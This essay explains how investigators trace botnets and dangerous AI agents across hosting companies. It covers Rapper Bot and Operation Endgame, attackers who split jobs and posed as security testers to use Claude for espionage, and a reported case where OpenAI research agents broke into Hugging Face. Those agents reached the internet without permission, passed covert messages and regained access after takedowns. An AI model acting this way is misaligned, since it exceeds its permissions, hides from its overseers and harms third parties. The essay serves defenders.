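Rapper Bot was a botnet of hacked video recorders and routers whose operators rented it out for flood attacks. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska reported in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* that the botnet had been attacking victims since at least 2021. On 6 August 2025, investigators searched the home of its alleged administrator, ended the botnet's ability to attack and took control of it. AWS, Google and DigitalOcean were among the companies that helped.

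An investigator tracing Rapper Bot subpoenaed an Arizona internet provider that hosted one of its control servers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The provider's records showed that someone had paid for the server's hosting account through PayPal. PayPal's records led to a Gmail account and to IP addresses the person had used. A subpoena to Google then showed that the Gmail account's owner had repeatedly searched for news about Rapper Bot.

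Each of those requests took time, and the botnet kept attacking in the meantime. According to the complaint, it carried out more than 370,000 attacks from April to early August, nearly 3,000 a day. Closing the Arizona account at once might have prevented some of them, but the operators could have moved to another host, and the investigators might have lost track of them. The prosecutors reported no further Rapper Bot attacks after the takeover, but they made that statement only 13 days later.

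Operation Endgame is a series of international actions against malware that began in May 2024. In the May 2025 round, authorities took down more than 300 servers in four days and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) says that Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, had supported the work since 2024, so the preparation took at least four and a half months.

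Another round took place from 15 to 19 June 2026. Authorities from Europe, the United States and Canada planned and carried it out together, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* puts the result at more than a hundred servers and domains. If the authorities had sent a separate report to each hosting company, some servers would have gone down within the hour and others weeks later, giving the operators plenty of time to move everything to the slower hosts.

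The Sality botnet took much longer to disrupt. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, dates it to at least 2003. It had no central C2 server to report, because infected machines passed messages directly to one another. Each machine kept a list of others to contact, and the security company CrowdStrike found a way to use those lists to cut off the operator.

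On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and the authorities cut off more than 15,000 infected computers from the botnet's operator. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that, according to Europol, the work went back to 2017, about nine years earlier. The computers were still infected after the takedown, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and clean them.

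### When a botnet comes back

Even a successful takedown may achieve little if the operator is running again a week later. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), one of the few studies of what happens next, describes how operations that spread malware responded to takedown attempts. Their reactions included moving elsewhere (displacement) and carrying on regardless (defiance).

In the June 2026 round of Operation Endgame, police took down servers used by StealC, a program that steals passwords. Five months later they seized another 102, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The operators may have rented these servers after the June takedown, or police may have missed some of them the first time. Only the rental dates, which the hosting companies have, would settle this.

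Other malware has clearly come back. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* mentions that DanaBot resurfaced after an earlier round. Arnold cites Latrodectus as another example and quotes an old saying in the field that takedowns without arrests only make criminals smarter. He expected a more lasting effect on VenomRAT, a tool for controlling other people's computers, because police had arrested its alleged developer.

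The first figures since then don't support the saying very well. Spamhaus counted 113 C2 servers for VenomRAT in the first half of 2026, down 39% from 185. But C2 servers of all kinds fell by 30%, so the arrest may have contributed little to VenomRAT's decline. Latrodectus, whose return had worried Arnold, dropped out of the top 20. Six months is a short time, and criminals may have switched to a different program.

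Arnold also predicted, mostly wrongly, that pressure on some hosting companies would push C2 servers to others, and named DigitalOcean, Contabo and ColoCrossing as likely destinations. Spamhaus found fewer new C2 servers at DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing in the first half of 2026, and only 8% more at Contabo, whose active count fell from 85 to 14. Some of the servers may have moved to companies that welcome them, such as Stark Industries, which entered the ranking in second place in the same half-year. A complaint to its abuse desk is unlikely to prompt any action.

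## Tracing a dangerous AI system to the machines that run it

Suppose the login attempts from 203.0.113.25 come from an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose its actions and then carries them out. Perhaps its operator gave it a harmless task, and it started guessing passwords because it needed a file on 198.51.100.7. The abuse desk can find instance B from the address and the time, as before. But disconnecting instance B may not stop the agent, because the parts of an AI system can run on machines at different companies.

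The victim sees traffic from the machine at 203.0.113.25, but that machine may only be relaying it. The agent software may run on another machine. This software keeps a record of the task, sends that record to the model, receives the next command, runs it and adds the result to the record. The model may run elsewhere. A large model needs accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations.

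| Place | What happens there | What stopping it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The machine whose traffic the victim sees | It sends the login attempts, possibly on behalf of another machine | Ends attacks from that address |
| The machine running the agent software | It stores the task, calls the model and carries out commands | Ends that agent, unless another machine has its files |
| The machines running the model | They turn each request into the next command | Ends every agent that depends on them |

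All three can also be the same computer. If a small model and the agent software both run on instance B, the abuse desk finds the whole system with one lookup.

### From the traffic to the model

In a harder version of the case, instance B is a hijacked web server, and the agent software runs at 192.0.2.44 (also reserved for examples) with a second cloud provider. The agent sends its requests to a large model through a model company's API. The trace then has four steps:

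1. Instance B's provider searches its flow records and finds that 192.0.2.44 had a connection to instance B at 14:07:32.
2. The second provider looks up who held 192.0.2.44 at that time and finds the instance running the agent software. Its flow records also show frequent encrypted connections to the model company.
3. The model company searches its API logs for requests from 192.0.2.44 around 14:07 and finds the account that sent them.
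4. The company blocks that account, which stops every agent using it, wherever the agent software runs.

The API logs may be the best evidence in the trace. Flow records show only that two machines exchanged packets, but a company that stores requests and replies might find a reply from 14:07:31 containing a command to try a password on 198.51.100.7. A company that doesn't store the text has to rely on timing, which is harder if the agent's machine shares its public address with others.

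The agent software also needs an API key, a secret string that the model company uses to identify which account to charge. If investigators can legally examine the instance's disk or memory, they may find the key and use it to identify the account without matching timestamps. But the key could be stolen, in which case the account belongs to another victim.

Some companies resell access to other companies' models. The model company's logs then lead only to the reseller, which has to look up its own customer, as a VPN company does. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately on rented accelerators, so there may be no model company to ask. Investigators then have to look up the address that the agent software connects to and find out who rents the machines there.

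### An investigation that began with the model

The trace can also start at the company that makes the model, as in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. It confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

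The attackers' software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The volume of activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several a second.

Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, and banned accounts as it found them. The ten days therefore don't show how long any one account stayed active. The report doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

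This case is a precedent for finding dangerous use of a model through the model company's records, but it covers only one of the three places. The attackers ran their hacking tools on separate machines, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only their use of Claude. It names no cloud provider and publishes no addresses that outsiders could check. Banning the accounts cut off the attackers' access to Claude but left them with their machines and any passwords they had stolen, and they could have connected the same tools to a different model. Anthropic also found signs that they had passed their access to some victims on to other teams.

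### The attack on Hugging Face

In a July 2026 case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments). The company didn't know which model was behind them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

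Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
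| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a server that supplies software packages, and takes it offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
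| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down everything using that family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the family still running and shuts it down |

The agent software and the model both ran at OpenAI, but the agents sent some of their traffic through a container at the cloud company Modal, where they had broken into a customer's application. Anyone who looked up the container's IP address would have found Modal and then that customer, who had not attacked anyone.

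OpenAI discovered its role through credentials rather than by tracing addresses. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an account at another company where the agents stored files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for help revoking credentials.

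By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began. OpenAI had been in touch with Hugging Face for at least three of them, and Hugging Face had the server name in its evidence, though an outsider may not recognize an internal name. Companies investigating AI attacks should probably exchange hostnames, account names and fingerprints of stolen keys early, as well as IP addresses. A match on any of these can let investigators skip several relays at once.

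In principle, an ordinary trace could have been faster. If Modal had records of what was connecting to the container, those records might have led to OpenAI's network after a single relay. But the agents also passed requests and results through short-lived tunnels and public websites, and each of those could have added another company to the trace.

### Nine days or three hours

If the login attack passes through three relays, each at a different company, each company has to find the right machine, work out which address was connected to it at 14:07:32, and pass that address to the next company. Each company can start only when the previous one has finished, so the total time is the sum of the time each one takes.

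There seem to be no published times for traces of this kind. As a rough guide, hosting companies took an average of 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes to act on abuse.ch's reports in 2018. The alternative below assumes that each company has an emergency contact who can answer within an hour:

```
Ordinary reports:    3 days 2 h 33 min × 3  =  9 days 7 h 39 min
Emergency contacts:  1 hour × 3             =  3 hours
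```

Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Assumption | Per relay | Three relays |
|---|---|---|
| abuse.ch's later mean, published in 2019 | 8 days 10 h 24 min | 25 days 7 h 12 min |
| abuse.ch's mean in 2018 | 3 days 2 h 33 min | 9 days 7 h 39 min |
| The EU's limit for emergency evidence orders | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Emergency contacts | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The abuse.ch times are for removing malware links, which is a different task from finding out who had connected to a machine. A provider with good records might answer a simple question about a connection faster than it decides whether to take down a customer's website. The EU row optimistically assumes that authorities send each new order immediately.

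A single slow company removes most of the benefit of emergency contacts. If two companies answer in an hour and the third takes the 2018 average, the trace takes more than three days. Suppose that each company has a 90% chance of answering within the hour and otherwise takes the 2018 average:

```
Chance that all three answer within an hour  =  0.9³  ≈  73%
Average time per relay   =  0.9 × 1 h + 0.1 × 74.55 h  ≈  8.4 hours
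Average for three relays                               ≈  25 hours
```

Most traces would take three hours or less, but the few that are delayed would raise the average to over a day. A provider's slowest response times therefore matter more than its typical ones.

Even a three-hour trace is slow compared with some of these attacks. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target and gain a foothold inside it. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one container to administering several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, according to Willison. A three-hour trace might not prevent the first break-in, but it could prevent much of what follows. A nine-day trace would mostly help investigators learn what had happened and whether the system was still running.

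The last relay leads to the machine running the agent software. That machine's provider and the model company must each do a search too, so the full trace would take about five hours with emergency contacts at every step.

The agent can change relays during the trace. This doesn't matter if each company kept records, because each one only has to look up who was connected at 14:07:32. A company without records can only watch for new connections, and it will learn nothing if the agent has stopped using that company's relay.

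### What has to be ready beforehand

Cloud providers need emergency contacts whom other providers can reach on weekends. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The person who answers a call from another provider should be able to run a lookup immediately and verify that the caller works there. Without that check, an attacker could pose as an abuse desk to find out how far the investigation had got.

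The person also needs records to search, including a port log where machines share a public address. If a company in the middle of the trace passes on an address without the port and the exact time, everyone after it may be unable to continue the trace.

Providers also need the authority to isolate a machine before telling the customer, because an agent that controls the customer's systems may be able to read the customer's messages. OpenAI reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. A warning posted there could have revealed which machines the defenders had found.

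The provider should therefore cut off the machine's network traffic first, then call a phone number it had on file before the attack. It should keep the disk and, if possible, the contents of memory, which may hold the agent's task, its record of past actions and its API key. Contracts need to allow these steps so that employees can act in an emergency without waiting for a lawyer.

Responders may also need to use AI. Hugging Face used it to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for defenders. A team that faced the same refusals during an emergency could easily use up its three hours looking for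 another model.

A model company also needs an up-to-date list of where each version of a model is running. OpenAI took six days after the reported shutdown to find the last remaining version, even though it owned the network and had help from outside investigators. OpenAI notes that this version had little traffic, which may be why its staff missed it.

### Government plans and powers

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading across the world's networks.

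The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses ruled out others. They therefore asked for fast attribution. They also wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the ability to carry one out. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

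An exercise can only show what its players thought they would need, but the Hugging Face attack supports their view that they would need attribution. Hugging Face had reported the attack as a crime. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. If the victim had been a power company and the suspect a foreign government, a wrong guess during those nine days could have done serious damage.

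*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making cloud providers responsible for much of this work. Providers would keep records that help investigators after an incident, verify who their largest AI customers are, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper rated cutting off an account as highly feasible because providers already do it. At the time, providers could not cut off a particular model unless they could see the customer's code or data.

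If a government ordered every cloud provider to stop a named model, the providers might not know which accounts were running it. A trace identifies one account that the provider can act on immediately, but it doesn't show whether other accounts are running the same model.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. This would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but it would do little about an open-weight or stolen model running on someone else's.

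The bill would also require developers to report some incidents, such as those involving ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. But this requirement covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack grew out of a structured test, so OpenAI might have been able to argue that it didn't have to report the attack.

### Where an AI system is easier to find than a botnet

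Like botnets, AI agents can hide behind hijacked machines and move between hosting companies. Hugging Face describes the agents' command-and-control as moving itself between public services. But in some ways, an AI system should be easier to find than a botnet.

Large models need unusual hardware, and a provider knows from its billing records which customers rent accelerators, how many and for how long. Heim and colleagues judged it very hard or impossible for customers to alter this information. They thought providers could probably use it, together with data such as power consumption, to detect large-scale training and use of models. A false name on the account wouldn't hide the hardware. Few customers rent enough accelerators for the most advanced models, so a provider could check each of them thoroughly.

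These records still aren't enough to identify a dangerous system. A company running a popular chatbot and a company running harmful agents may use similar hardware in similar ways. Heim and colleagues also warn that customers could disguise some of the technical signs, which would probably reduce performance, or divide the work among several providers.

An agent also has to contact its model constantly. Malware that checks for orders once an hour can escape sampled flow records, but an agent needs a reply from the model every time it decides what to do. Take the intruder that carried out 94 actions on one of AWS's decoys. If it made one request per action and each took 20 packets, it would have exchanged 1,880 packets with its model. At a sampling rate of one packet in 300, the chance of recording at least one is:

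```
1 − (1 − 1/300)^1,880  ≈  99.8%
```

Those records would be useful for confirming a suspicion but much less useful for finding the agent, because many honest customers' programs contact the same model companies all day.

If the agent depends on a hosted model, the model company can also stop it without finding either of the other machines. The company is like a cooperative owner of a botnet's command-and-control (C2) server.

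### Where it is harder

These advantages shrink with the size of the model. The parameters, the numbers that make up a model, have to fit in the accelerators' memory. At one byte per parameter, a rough calculation gives:

```
1 trillion parameters  =  1,000 GB  →  at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB each
8 billion parameters   =  8 GB      →  one accelerator, with plenty of room
```

The small model would be hard to pick out among ordinary customers' workloads, and someone could run it at home without renting anything. Even 13 accelerators wouldn't stand out at a company that rents them by the thousand. A user commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that GLM-5.2, the model that analysed the attack, could run on four Sparks, Nvidia's desktop computers for AI. Searching for large users of hardware is therefore most likely to find systems that are training a model or running a great many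 agents at once.

A system that attacks nobody is even harder to trace, because there is no victim to report it. It could rent a few machines with a valid card, pay its bills and avoid scanning or password guessing, so an abuse desk would have no reason to look it up and decoys wouldn't catch it.

OpenAI's agents went through a quieter period like this. They were leaving one another messages by mid-May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Until they began using other companies' services, only OpenAI could have noticed, and it did so several times. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In the similar case of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, the customer's own training records revealed the source.

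*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, as arguing that monitoring an agent after the fact is no longer enough. Timsah wants companies to test and contain their systems before people use them. That seems right for a system that attracts little attention, since a trace can't begin until someone notices something.

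### Copies that survive

The infected machines in most botnets wait for orders, so they do little harm once police have seized the command-and-control (C2) servers. But a machine with its own copy of a model and the agent software doesn't need orders, so if responders miss one copy, it can carry on with the task and perhaps make more copies.

Suppose that responders have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them falls quickly:

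| Copies | Chance of finding every one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

In practice, the chances of finding each copy wouldn't be independent. Finding one could reveal the rest if they all used the same API key or paid with the same card, but it might reveal nothing about the others if each ran an open-weight model at a different provider under a different name.

In both the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the model apparently stayed on its developer's machines. But OpenAI's agents showed that a system can recover from a takedown without copying the model. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, revoked the credentials and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, using folder names.

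On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the same system, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders who shut down a dangerous system therefore also need to look for the notes, keys and accounts it leaves behind, because another agent might find them.

If there are many copies, responders may do better to locate them all before isolating any, as police do with botnets. But that gives the system more time to do harm and spread. Responders can avoid this tradeoff with a hosted model by having the model company block the account while they keep looking for the machines. If the copies are privately run, they have to decide how much damage to accept while they search.

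### A wrongful shutdown against a delay

Most machines that a trace passes through belong to innocent people. Instance B in this version of the case is a hijacked web server, and Modal's customer had only left an application open to attack. Isolating such a machine will often hurt a victim, even when the trace is correct.

One way to weigh the risks is to compare the expected harm of acting with that of waiting. If *p* is the probability that the machine is part of the dangerous system, isolating it makes sense when:

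```
p × harm from delay  >  (1 − p) × harm from a wrongful shutdown
```

Suppose a delay would cost the victims $50,000 and wrongly isolating a small shop's server would cost the shop $1,000. Isolating the server is then worthwhile if the provider is more than about 2% sure it has the right one. If the provider could only suspend a whole platform like Railway, at a cost of perhaps $10 million, it would need to be more than 99.5% sure. These amounts are invented, but they show why providers need to be able to isolate a single machine, and why they should act more narrowly when the evidence is weaker.

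This rule becomes dangerous if people estimate the harm from delay as catastrophic, because even a tiny probability of that harm then seems to justify shutting down almost anything. A forged report could be enough to trigger a shutdown. Emergency isolation should therefore require evidence besides the report, such as a matching flow record. It could also end automatically after a few hours unless a second person confirms it.

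An unwarranted shutdown sometimes does little harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test, although they had already linked the scanning to agents that were using an internal server as a message board and a way into the network. Stopping that run as a precaution would have lost them only some results and computing time, though it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs.

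Countering a dangerous AI system does the most collateral damage when nobody can locate it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice against a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue AI.

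Vermeer roughly estimates that exposing a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Data centre buildings might protect the machines inside, while the pulse could wreck the power grids people depend on, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the internet would also do great harm, and it probably wouldn't fully work because traffic could take so many other routes. The specialised AI remains speculative and might itself get out of control.

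Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that governments need to plan before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but says they are probably essential to any overall strategy. To use them, responders must first know which network or data centre the AI is running in.
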